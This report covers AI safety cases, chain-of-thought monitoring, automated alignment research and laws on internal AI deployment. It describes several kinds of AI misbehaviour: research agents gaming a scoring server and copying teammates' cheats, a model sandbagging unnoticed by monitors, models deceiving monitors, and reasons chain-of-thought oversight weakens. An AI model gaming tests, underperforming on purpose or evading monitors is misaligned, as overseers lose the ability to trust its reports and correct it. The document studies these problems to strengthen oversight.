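Responsibility is clearer under the guidelines than it was in the July pause. The senior leaders in charge of a run are directly accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in their performance reviews. Internal oversight bodies such as the Safety and Security Committee can see the safety case, and auditors get enough access to check it. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, the company must immediately begin its procedure for pausing every affected run. After investigating a serious incident, it must publish its findings.

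OpenAI called these guidelines initial and was still introducing them internally when it published them.

### Why the standard is lower than in aviation or nuclear power

OpenAI describes safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because unpredictable complexity appears at each new level of AI capability.

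Anyone writing a safety case before one of OpenAI's large training runs has to make claims about a model that does not exist yet. Aircraft engineers, by contrast, can take a wing apart, calculate the loads on it and test it until it breaks before passengers board an aircraft of the same design. AI is "grown more than designed", in Pachocki's words, and the large runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them. Evidence from a smaller model helps only if the larger one behaves similarly, and Pachocki says no satisfactory theory predicts whether it will.

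Testing can't easily fill the gap. If a model behaves well in all of 10,000 independent tests, the usual statistical rule gives 95% confidence only that it misbehaves in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 cases. A company that gives the model a million tasks could still see about 300 failures, any of which might be serious. Even this limit holds only if the model behaves the same way at work as in tests, which is doubtful if it can recognise a test.

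Airlines and nuclear operators also have to satisfy regulators outside the company. Under OpenAI's guidelines, auditors can check a safety case, but only the company's own executives have vetoes. OpenAI or a government could fix this weakness by giving an outside body a veto, but better science would not fix it.

### Why chains of thought are becoming weaker evidence

OpenAI has mainly checked whether its alignment training works by reading its models' chains of thought. Three weeks before the guidelines appeared, Pachocki warned that this method was becoming less reliable.

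The method depends on developers rewarding a model for its results and not for its written reasoning, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide a bad intention there. If the model has to reason in writing to plan something harmful, a monitor can read the plan. OpenAI hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users mainly to avoid pressure to train that reasoning to look acceptable.

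Researchers knew that the method might not last. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper with contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, called it a "new and fragile opportunity". Later that year, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* still said that reading a model's reasoning could be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs. OpenAI also studied how well models can control what they write in their reasoning, and found the reasoning "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". But the system card for Astra, published in September, reports that the model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

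Pachocki gives three causes. The first is that models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of these exchanges, so the pressure to look acceptable can spread to the reasoning. The second is that models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. The third is that better pretraining has made models much more capable without any written reasoning, and a monitor can't read a harmful plan that a model works out without writing it down.

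Each cause makes a clean record less informative. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a training run produces a model with a dangerous hidden aim, and that monitors never raise false alarms. If reading the chain of thought would expose such a model 95% of the time, a clean record lowers the chance that the model is dangerous from 10% to about 0.6%. If the detection rate is 50%, the chance falls only to about 5%, and if it is 20%, only to about 8%. The executives reviewing the safety case would see the same clean record at all three detection rates.

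This also makes OpenAI's claim about Astra's alignment harder to confirm. Pachocki says that Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, which may well be true, but OpenAI has less reliable ways to check this than it had for the earlier model. *Astra is hard to monitor*, an essay on LessWrong, calls it alarming that OpenAI is relying primarily on a method that its own chief scientist says is weakening.

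Pachocki thinks these problems may be solvable, and hopes to combine written reasoning with evidence from inside the network. He doubts that any company has yet solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common.

A safety case can still use the chain of thought if it also reports how much the model can do without written reasoning and how well it can disguise its reasoning when testers ask it to. OpenAI would have to measure both again for every new model, because the chain of thought may be weaker evidence about GPT-5.6 Sol's successor than it was about GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model could carry out the feared action without written reasoning, a clean chain of thought should count for almost nothing as evidence, and a reviewer with no other strong evidence would have good grounds for a veto.

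## Using AI researchers to do alignment research

Better evidence about alignment has to come from alignment research, and AI companies want AI systems to do much of that research too. If AI makes models more capable faster than people can learn to control them, it might also speed up research on control. But a company that uses AI this way relies on one model for evidence that the next one is safe.

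### OpenAI's Superalignment plan

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI announced a new team led by Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. Companies then aligned their models mainly by having people rate answers and training the models towards the answers people preferred. OpenAI expected this to fail once models became much smarter than the people rating them.

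To help solve this problem, the team wanted to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", then use vast amounts of compute to scale up its work and align more capable systems. To make the first automated researcher trustworthy, the team would use AI systems to help people judge tasks that are hard to evaluate, and would automate the search for bad behaviour and for problems inside the network. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its checks caught them.

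OpenAI gave itself four years and promised the effort 20% of the compute it had already secured. It also said a solution would have to include evidence that convinced the machine learning and safety community, so the company would not be the only judge of its success.

The team lasted about ten months. In May 2024, Goldman (2024) relayed a report that OpenAI had dissolved it and would fold its work into broader research. Leike resigned. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never received the promised compute and got far less, through an ordinary budget that the company reassessed every quarter.

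OpenAI kept the goal after the team ended, and still wants its planned automated AI researcher to work on alignment. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives that company's current reasoning, which is that models already help build their successors, so alignment research may need the same help to keep up. Leike now works on this at Anthropic with Jan Hendrik Kirchner, and they began with a problem they had both studied at OpenAI.

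### How a weak model can train a stronger one

That problem is how people could supervise a model more capable than they are. Nobody had a superhuman model to experiment on, so *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) used a weak model in place of the human supervisors. The method, called weak-to-strong supervision, has three steps.

1. Researchers train a small model on correct answers and measure how well it does. This is the weak teacher.
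2. The teacher labels new examples, making some mistakes, and the researchers train a much larger model on those labels.
3. For comparison, they train the same large model on correct answers. Its score is the ceiling, the best that the large model could be expected to do.

The large model might learn to copy its teacher's mistakes. But it may have already learned during pre-training what a good answer looks like, in which case the teacher only has to show it which task to do.

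Burns and colleagues measure success by the performance gap recovered (PGR), which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes out as:

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

Suppose the weak teacher gets 60% of the answers right and the ceiling is 90%. If the large model scores 75% after learning from the teacher, it has recovered 15 of the 30 points, and the PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the large model is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means the teacher's mistakes did not lower its score.

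When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models. It recovered nearly 80% when the training also strengthened its confidence in its own predictions. The results were much worse for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, which is the task closest to how companies align models.

Burns and colleagues give two reasons the real problem may be harder than their experiments. Future models will have learned a great deal about how people behave, so they may imitate human errors more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's. GPT-4's training data also included plenty of human-level work, whereas no model has been trained on examples of superhuman work. A separate limit is that researchers can't calculate a PGR without correct answers, which they won't have for tasks that no person can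 judge.

### Anthropic's nine automated researchers

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher was a small open model with half a billion weights, and the student had four billion. The task was to predict which of two chat answers people would prefer. Each copy of Claude had its own sandbox, a closed-off space for writing code and training models. The copies shared their findings on a forum and their code in a common store. They could submit predictions as often as they liked to a remote server, which returned a PGR.

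To set a human baseline, two of the authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. Their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 combined hours of work that cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. With the teacher and ceiling from the example above, the student would score about 67% using the humans' best method and 89% using the agents' best method.

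The comparison favours the agents somewhat. They were free to invent new methods while the two people tuned existing ones, and two people working eight hours a day for a week put in only 112 hours, compared with the agents' 800. But any company could afford the $18,000 the agents cost, and few could hire enough alignment researchers to do 800 hours of work in five days.

Human researchers still chose the problem and how to score the results, and they gave each agent a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the training data. Agents without these starting points soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. But agents that had to follow a fixed series of steps did worse than agents that planned their own work.

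The agents also cheated, in ways none of the authors had predicted. The server never revealed the correct answers, but an agent could work one out by changing its prediction for a single test question and seeing whether the score rose. Agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about. On a set of maths problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the teacher. Anthropic found these entries and disqualified them. Limiting submissions stopped the cheating only when agents were allowed around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

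The best method worked fairly well on new subjects, with a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code. The code score was about twice the human baseline. The second-best method had a PGR of 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on code.

It is less clear whether the agents' ideas work on larger models. Wen and colleagues tried one of them on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system, and gained half a point, which could easily have been chance. They suspect they asked the model for its preferences too crudely. Anthropic describes the tested method as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues say its PGR was 0.78, so we can't tell from this trial how the method with a PGR of 0.97 would have done.

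A follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), gave agents a more practical problem. The agents, built with Claude Opus 4.8, retrained a model to remove one known fault at a time, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The researchers also collected ideas from 28 people who averaged two and a half years in AI safety and had up to eight hours each. On average, the agents overtook the best human idea after six hours. Anthropic reports that this time the best method still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. However, the people submitted their ideas once, while the agents could revise theirs after every score, so the experiment shows only that agents with feedback can beat people without it.

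### Why alignment results are hard to check

In both experiments, the agents could measure their success with a numerical score, but most alignment research has no such score. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that agents could therefore produce convincing but badly wrong evidence that a model is safe, even if they are not trying to deceive anyone.

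They distinguish "crisp" tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from "fuzzy" ones, on which experts can reasonably disagree. Capabilities research is mostly crisp, because a researcher can train a model, run a benchmark and see whether the score went up. An alignment researcher wants to know whether a powerful model would do serious harm if it had the chance, but can't safely give it that chance. The researcher has to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much they reveal about the original question. Nobody can score that judgement, and people may be consistently bad at it.

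Scientists in other fields make bad judgements too, but later experiments usually expose the errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 led physicists to abandon the idea. But if a company's safety assessment is too optimistic, the company may deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

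Human alignment researchers face the same difficulty, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why delegating the work to AI agents could make the difficulty worse. Training an agent on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested.

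Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that ten papers each conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million (0.2^10). But if all ten rest on the same assumption about how models work, and that assumption has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 10%. A reviewer could check every paper carefully and still be far too confident in their combined evidence.

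Bowkis and colleagues can't say how often such errors occur, because undetected errors don't appear in the data. They cite rates for misbehaviour that testers caught. For instance, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time. This shows that models produce misleading work under pressure, but it doesn't show that the work would get past a careful reviewer.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* takes up their argument and describes its own problem as comparatively safe to automate, because benchmarks chosen in advance measure whether a fix works. It is sensible to limit automation to such problems for now, but that still leaves people with the fuzzy question of whether a model that passes a deception benchmark has stopped deceiving or has stopped only in the situations the benchmark covers.

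### How cheating spreads between agents

Wen and colleagues' agents learned from one another through their forum and shared code. This helps good ideas spread, but it can also spread bad ones. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade agents to rig their code to pass and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task.

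When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Among agents that could open a record of their teammates' work, 94% cheated if the record contained a cheat marked "accepted", and 4% cheated if it contained only honest work. Rejecting the cheats gave limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 of them, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated.

Warnings from honest agents worked if they came early enough. After reading a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record showed a cheat without a verdict, and 82% cheated when the record marked it as accepted. Vaid suggests that this helps explain a case study by Paglieri and colleagues, in which some research agents reported a cheat to the others in their group but had no tools to stop it from spreading. Such reports help a company only if someone with the power to stop the work reads them before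 other agents have copied the cheat.

Most of Vaid's experiments used a single OpenAI model, and all the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test. The effect varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied its teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so a company can't assume that its own agents won't copy cheats.

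These results matter for alignment research because a test for a fuzzy property is likely to be faulty. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests, and giving honest agents a way to reverse an acceptance. A note saying that an audit had reversed one acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, but most agents still cheated.

### Keeping people in the research

Some researchers think companies shouldn't aim to automate the work at all. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025), a paper written at Meta, proposes that companies build AI systems specifically to do research with people. Companies already train models to be good at coding and measure the results, and the paper proposes that they do the same for collaboration.

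People would stay involved in every stage of the research. They would work with AI systems to choose problems, design benchmarks, suggest methods, plan and run experiments, and study what went wrong. They would also help write the values that models should follow.

Weston and Foerster expect joint research by people and AI systems to be safer because people could steer it at each step and would find it easier to follow. A system that improves itself alone might pursue a badly specified goal, since an instruction to "solve AI" leaves out what people need. They also expect joint research to be faster, because people and AI systems are good at different things. The field's big advances have often needed new data and new methods at the same time, and researchers found these only after many failed attempts.

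Weston and Foerster expect successful co-improvement to lead, with human guidance along the way, to a superintelligence that can improve itself, so their proposal is only a partial alternative to self-improving AI. They also describe nearly every decision as joint, but don't settle who prevails if a researcher and an AI system disagree. A company that adopted the plan would have to decide this, because researchers would only be advisers if the system could overrule them.

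Their claim about speed looks weaker than it did in December 2025. In the August 2026 experiment, guidance from experienced researchers didn't improve the agents' results. Working alongside the agents would also take a lot of time, and people are already short of time for review. Sitting with Wen and colleagues' agents for all 800 hours would have taken one person 20 forty-hour weeks.

But both experiments had a score to guide the agents. Without one, agents have much less to learn from, and a person's judgement about which results matter is worth more. People and AI working together can therefore probably compete with fully automated research on problems that lack a clear score, but will probably lose on problems that have one. This is awkward for safety, because capabilities research mostly has clear scores and alignment research often doesn't. A company that automated whatever it could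 and kept people for the rest would speed up its capabilities research more than its alignment research. To keep them moving at the same pace, it would have to slow its capabilities research, and its competitors might not do the same.

### Can a company build trust in small steps?

A company needs to know that an agent is trustworthy before it relies on the agent's alignment research, but it hopes to use that research to find out which agents are trustworthy. If neither can be done without first doing the other, the plan fails.

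The usual reply is that no agent has to assess itself. Bowkis and colleagues describe how this would work, although they doubt that it will. People begin with Agent 0, which is weak enough for them to check. Agent 0 helps them gather evidence about Agent 1, which is slightly more capable. If the evidence is good enough, Agent 1 helps them assess Agent 2, and so on.

Whether small steps help depends on how quickly the risk falls as the steps get smaller. Suppose assessing a much more capable model in one leap carries a 20% chance of wrongly calling it safe, and a company divides the leap into ten equal steps. If the risk shrinks in proportion to step size, each step carries a 2% risk, and the chance of at least one error is 18% (1 − 0.98^10), almost as high as for the single leap. If the risk shrinks with the square of step size, each step carries a 0.2% risk, and the total risk is about 2%.

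Weak-to-strong experiments give the reply some support. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that a student recovered much of the gap between its teacher's performance and its own ceiling when that gap was small, and steadily less as the gap grew. Burns and colleagues improved their results on chess puzzles by passing the supervision through models of intermediate strength. Neither experiment shows how fast the risk of a wrong safety assessment would fall. In both, the researchers also had the correct answers and could see when a step had failed.

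The calculation also assumes that errors at different steps are independent. If Agent 3 can't recognise some kind of deception, it may help approve an Agent 4 with the same blind spot, and extra steps would only pass it on. The start of the chain is also uncertain, because people have to establish that Agent 0 isn't scheming without relying on Agent 0 itself. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra can underperform on purpose without the company's monitors noticing.

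A company can avoid this circularity wherever it can check an agent's work without trusting the agent. Wen and colleagues did this by testing the agents' methods on new datasets. Bowkis and colleagues suggest ways to extend such checks to fuzzy work. Testers could give an agent the records of a research project that finished after the agent's training data ended, and see whether it reaches conclusions that people already know to be right. They could also test the reviewers by having an agent hide errors in a collection of papers.

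These checks depend on people knowing the answer or recognising it. The circularity objection is therefore weak against today's agents when they work on problems with a reliable score, but it becomes stronger as companies delegate more of the judgement. In the later stage that Bowkis and colleagues describe, agents increasingly assemble the safety assessment themselves, using concepts unfamiliar to people, while people decide what to fund and evaluate the results. The executives who approved the next model would then be answerable for an argument they couldn't follow. To avoid this, a company would have to stop at the last agent whose safety people could still confirm.

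## Laws covering AI used only inside the company that built it

A company still largely decides for itself whether to stop at that point. Most product law applies when a company sells something or releases it to the public. A toymaker can build unsafe prototypes because no child can be hurt until one reaches a shop. But by the time a new AI model goes on sale and the law applies, the company may have retired the automated AI researcher that built it.

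Some laws apply before a product is released. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* notes that US nuclear regulators keep inspectors at power plants, and that drug companies must submit their plans for a trial before it begins. Laws in the EU, California and New York partly cover the internal use of AI. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

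### Whether the EU AI Act reaches internal use

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is unclear on whether it covers internal deployment. In *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, Pistillo (2026) argues from the wording that the Act could apply, with narrow exceptions.

The Act applies to companies that "put into service" an AI system in the EU, which it defines to include supplying a system "for own use". It also applies to organisations in the EU that use an AI system, and to systems elsewhere if someone uses their output in the EU. An American company could therefore come under the Act by giving its staff in Paris a coding agent that no customer has, or by running the agent in California and sending its output to Paris.

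The Act treats models and systems separately, which complicates the argument. A model is the trained network, and a system is the model together with the tools and permissions that let it act. The duties that matter most for automated research apply to general-purpose models, but only when a company "places them on the market", which doesn't seem to include internal use. Pistillo's answer relies on Recital 97, in the Act's explanatory preamble. Under this recital, a company that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service has also placed the model on the market. A research agent needs tools and permissions, so almost any model that powers one would count.

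The best argument on the other side comes from the same recital, which exempts models used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A company could argue that its customers buy the successor model, which its engineers could have built without the agent, only more slowly. This argument gets weaker as agents do more of the work. Anthropic, where Claude writes more than 80% of the merged code, would find it hard to argue that Claude is not essential to its products.

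Companies might also rely on two exceptions for research. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system goes into service. This covers a company's work on a new model, but not what the model does once staff rely on it. Article 2(6) excludes systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development, and a company might well describe AI research as science.

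Pistillo thinks Article 2(6) is narrower than that, because the Act distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research. Pistillo uses EU chemicals law to show where the line might fall. Under that law, scientific research means controlled work with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product research includes scaling up production. By analogy, training a small deceptive model to study deception would be scientific, and finding ways to use GPUs more efficiently would be product-oriented. Pistillo acknowledges that the analogy is imperfect. Scientific research can be very large, as at the Large Hadron Collider, and a discovery about how networks learn may end up in the next product.

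For a research agent that helps build commercial models, Pistillo's reading is more convincing. But in January 2026, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* described key boundaries of the Act as untested. The argument also depends on a connection to Europe, so a company that kept both the agent and its results away from European staff would have a better case for exemption.

### What the Code of Practice asks about automated research

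The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out how companies that sign it can meet their duties under the Act. It lists the ability to automate AI research and development among the sources of "systemic risk". If the Act covers internal models, companies that signed the Code must test those models for this ability.

When these companies place a model on the market, they must give the EU's AI Office a Model Report. It describes how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The company must also outline how it plans to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI systems. These requirements address automated research more directly than the two state laws, which don't mention it.

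Under the Code, a company may continue to develop or use a model only if it has determined that the model's systemic risks are acceptable, but each company writes its own criteria for making that decision. If an internal model doesn't count as placed on the market, the AI Office receives no Model Report about it. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, officials would then have to rely mainly on the company's general description of its safety procedures and on reports of serious incidents.

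### What California and New York require

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) explicitly addresses internal use. Its main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. New York's RAISE Act uses the same thresholds and applies to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

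Under both laws, "deploying" a model means making it available to a third party, so a company doesn't have to publish a transparency report about a model that only its staff use. But the company must publish a safety framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. The framework must also explain how the company reviews its safeguards before using a model "extensively internally".

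The company then has to follow its framework, which gives legal force to commitments that used to be voluntary, such as capability thresholds. It can still weaken those commitments, as long as it publishes the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days.

The table sets out the other main duties, using the amended text of the RAISE Act from the New York State Senate.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
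|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets | Every three months, or on another schedule that the office accepts |
| Critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened |
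| Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Registration | None | Before developing or operating a model, renewed at least every two years |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes, for staff who handle these risks | None in the Act |

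In both California and New York, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. New York can also charge a company $1,000 for each day it fails to register. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that SB 53 covers. It equals one day of AI use by about 417 researchers at $2,400 each, the median daily use among OpenAI's researchers in October.

Companies send California their summaries through a confidential portal, which Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes. Both states exempt the summaries from public records requests. Both laws require officials to review incident reports, but neither requires them to review the summaries. The duty to send summaries covers only "any assessment" of risk from internal use, so a company that made no assessment in a quarter could argue that it had nothing to send.

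The definition of catastrophic risk leaves out much of what makes automated research worrying. It covers only the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model helping someone make a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A company whose agents had taken over most of its research could truthfully report that it saw little risk of such an incident, and would not have to mention how fast its research was going.

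SB 53 also defines critical safety incidents narrowly. Loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts even if no one is injured, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. In September 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 had not covered the attack by OpenAI's models.

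California may soon go further. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies that same month to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of a tougher bill he had vetoed two years earlier. On November 18, the state released what the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) calls next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight.

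### Six months with an unreleased model

Suppose a large AI company has offices in San Francisco, New York and Paris, and has signed the Code of Practice. On February 1, 2027, its staff start using a new model that is more capable than anything the company sells. Agents running on this model do most of the research for its successor, which the company releases on August 1. The company never releases the first model, and no serious incident occurs.

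California requires the company to review its safeguards before February 1, following its framework, if the company considers this use "extensive". Neither state law defines the word. If the company sent its last summary on January 31, the next is due around April 30, when agents have been working on the successor for three months. Officials may still not learn that the new model exists, because the law requires the company to summarize its risk assessments but does not require it to list models. The company could also choose to report every six months, if that is "reasonable", and the summary would then arrive just before the successor's release.

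New York would require much the same, but the company would need the office's agreement to move to a longer schedule. The office would already know about the company from its registration. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires that registration to include the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but nothing about its models.

If Pistillo is right, the EU's AI Office should receive a Model Report at about the time the staff in Paris start using the model. Otherwise, it would receive no report on this model. The Model Report on its successor in August might describe how the company built the newer model.

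| Law | When an official would probably first learn of the model | What could delay this |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, if it covers the model | Around February 1 | The company keeps the model and its results out of Europe |
| EU AI Act, if it does not | August 1 at the earliest | The successor's report doesn't mention the model |
| SB 53 | Around April 30 | The company sets a longer schedule, or its summary doesn't mention the model |
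| RAISE Act | Around April 30 | The office accepts a longer schedule, or the summary doesn't mention the model |

If the company were progressing 1.9 times as fast as before, which is METR's central estimate for Anthropic, it would make as much progress in the three months before the first summary was due as it used to make in nearly six. Neither state law gives officials the power to stop the project once they find out about it.

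Officials might learn sooner if something went wrong. If the agents deceived the company's monitors in March, badly enough to count as a critical safety incident, the company would have to tell California within 15 days of discovering the incident and New York within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. Neither state's deadline helps if nobody at the company notices. The Code sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for serious incidents, depending on their severity. An employee who handles these risks could also go to California's attorney general at any time, with legal protection, if they had reasonable cause to believe that the project posed a specific and substantial danger to the public.

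The company, not the executives who approved the project, would pay the penalty for breaking either state's reporting rules. In New York, the company could also argue that another "person, entity, or factor" was responsible for any harm, and a court might have to decide whether an AI agent is a "factor".

### What the reports leave out

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* identifies three gaps in these laws. One is unclear scope, as with the word "extensively". Another is that the laws are written as if a product stays much the same between assessments. Customers want stable versions, but a company can change an internal system every day. For example, a company might assess a model in January, then spend February training it on the company's own code and connecting it to more tools. By March the system may have very different abilities, but if the company treats each change as minor,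 it doesn't have to disclose anything new until the next quarterly summary.

Officials still receive summaries without the test results behind them, and can't check whether the summaries are accurate. The EU has the power to demand more documents, but that is of little use when officials don't know that a system exists.

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose what the reports should contain. They would include any model that does "privileged" work such as AI research or generating training data, even if the public can use it too. This is sensible, since a model doesn't become a less important part of the company's research when the company starts selling it. Their full list covers the models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance, but they suggest that companies begin with four questions:

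1. What worrying behaviour does the company monitor for, and what will it do if it finds some?
2. How do the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones?
3. What safeguards apply to the internal models?
4. What proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

In the example, officials would have learned about the unreleased model from an honest answer to the second question. The fourth question reveals the most about human control, but regulators should also ask how many planted faults the experts catch.

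Charnock and colleagues want companies to report every 90 days, or sooner if the way they use their models changes significantly. This would help with systems that change between assessments, although each company would still decide what counts as significant. Charnock and colleagues also concede that outsiders would find the reports hard to verify. Giving outsiders direct access to a company's systems can reveal more than its reports. David Rein, who works at METR, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic could not have disclosed these because it did not know about them.

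### Objections about secrecy and cost

Companies have good reasons to keep some of this information from the public. Describing how they use models in training could give competitors ideas, and figures on compute could reveal a new model long before its release. Charnock and colleagues also warn that if one company announced a large shift of compute to internal research, others might feel they had to follow. Details of monitoring could help attackers, or the models themselves, evade it, and a company required to publish its weaknesses may stop looking for them.

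They propose publishing only general summaries and giving the details to regulators or trusted auditors in confidence. This largely answers the concern about competitors but is less convincing about theft, because a government office holding security details from every leading AI company would be an obvious target for spies. Inspectors could reduce this risk by reading the most sensitive material at the company and leaving it there.

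The objection about cost is weaker, because companies with revenue above $500 million already test their models and write long system cards, so a quarterly report should add little expense. Difficult benchmarks do take compute and staff time to run, and New York will charge the companies for the cost of running its new office. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost to come from setting up the reports, though they haven't measured it. Having to wait for official approval would cost companies far more because it would delay their research, but neither the state laws nor Charnock and colleagues' proposal requires it.

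*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* warns that rules that are too broad could burden legitimate research and discourage useful experiments. The revenue limit protects small companies from most of this, but it doesn't protect a small safety team inside a large company.

### Making companies track self-improvement in public

OpenAI has proposed requiring companies to publicly track their progress towards AI self-improvement. This would give the public information that it now gets only if companies choose to publish it, because the state laws keep the summaries confidential. The rule would be less of a burden for OpenAI, which already publishes such figures, than for more secretive competitors, but that is no reason to reject it.

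Deciding what to track is difficult. Claude "leads" 26% of the work at Anthropic, and OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help, but nobody can tell from these figures which company is closer to self-improvement. If the law let each company choose its own measures, a company might show impressive ones to investors and reassuring ones to regulators.

A useful rule would require every company to publish the same few measures, such as how long agents usually work without human intervention and how much of the training process they can change without a person's approval. An outside auditor would have to check the numbers. Publishing them would give legislators and the public some warning while people still do much of the research, but it wouldn't slow any company down and could make competitors hurry.

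### Whether a law can define a closed loop

Narayanan proposes regulating closed loops instead of compute. A practical advantage of compute limits is that a company can calculate before training whether a model will exceed 10^26 operations. But these limits are based on how much computing went into a model, not what the company uses it for.

Automated research could also make compute limits obsolete. Suppose a model of a certain ability takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train, so both state laws cover it. If research agents then find a way to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the compute, the new model takes 2 × 10^25 operations and neither law covers it. Better research agents would bring capable models below the limit sooner. California's Department of Technology must review the definition every year, which may not be often enough.

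A law could easily define the full loop as an AI system designing, training and testing its successor, which then takes over the research, with no person making a decision along the way. A company could easily evade that definition by having an employee click "approve" once per generation. Legislators could require "meaningful" human oversight to rule this out, but both state laws already use that word in their definitions of catastrophic risk and leave it undefined.

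A broader definition would cover too much. Pistillo mentions AlphaEvolve, a coding agent announced by Google DeepMind in 2025, which made the training of its own underlying models more efficient. That is a small loop, but AlphaEvolve does not come close to running a company's research. The word "successor" is also hard to apply to a model that changes a little every day. A ban on the complete loop could come too late, since a company could automate everything except one approval before the ban applied.

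A more practical law would list the decisions that a person must make. These could include starting a large training run, giving agents wider permissions, changing the systems that monitor them, and replacing the model that does the research. For each decision, the company would have to name the person responsible and keep the evidence that person saw. It would also have to test its reviewers with planted faults to show that they reject bad work. This would give people the points of control that Narayanan wants.

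Compute could still determine which companies the rule applies to. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, rules based on what a system does are better targeted but depend on what companies report, while numerical limits are easier to verify but can cover the wrong systems. A law that combined both approaches would still need inspectors who could read the company's logs.

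## US government agreements, outside auditors and the power to withhold a model

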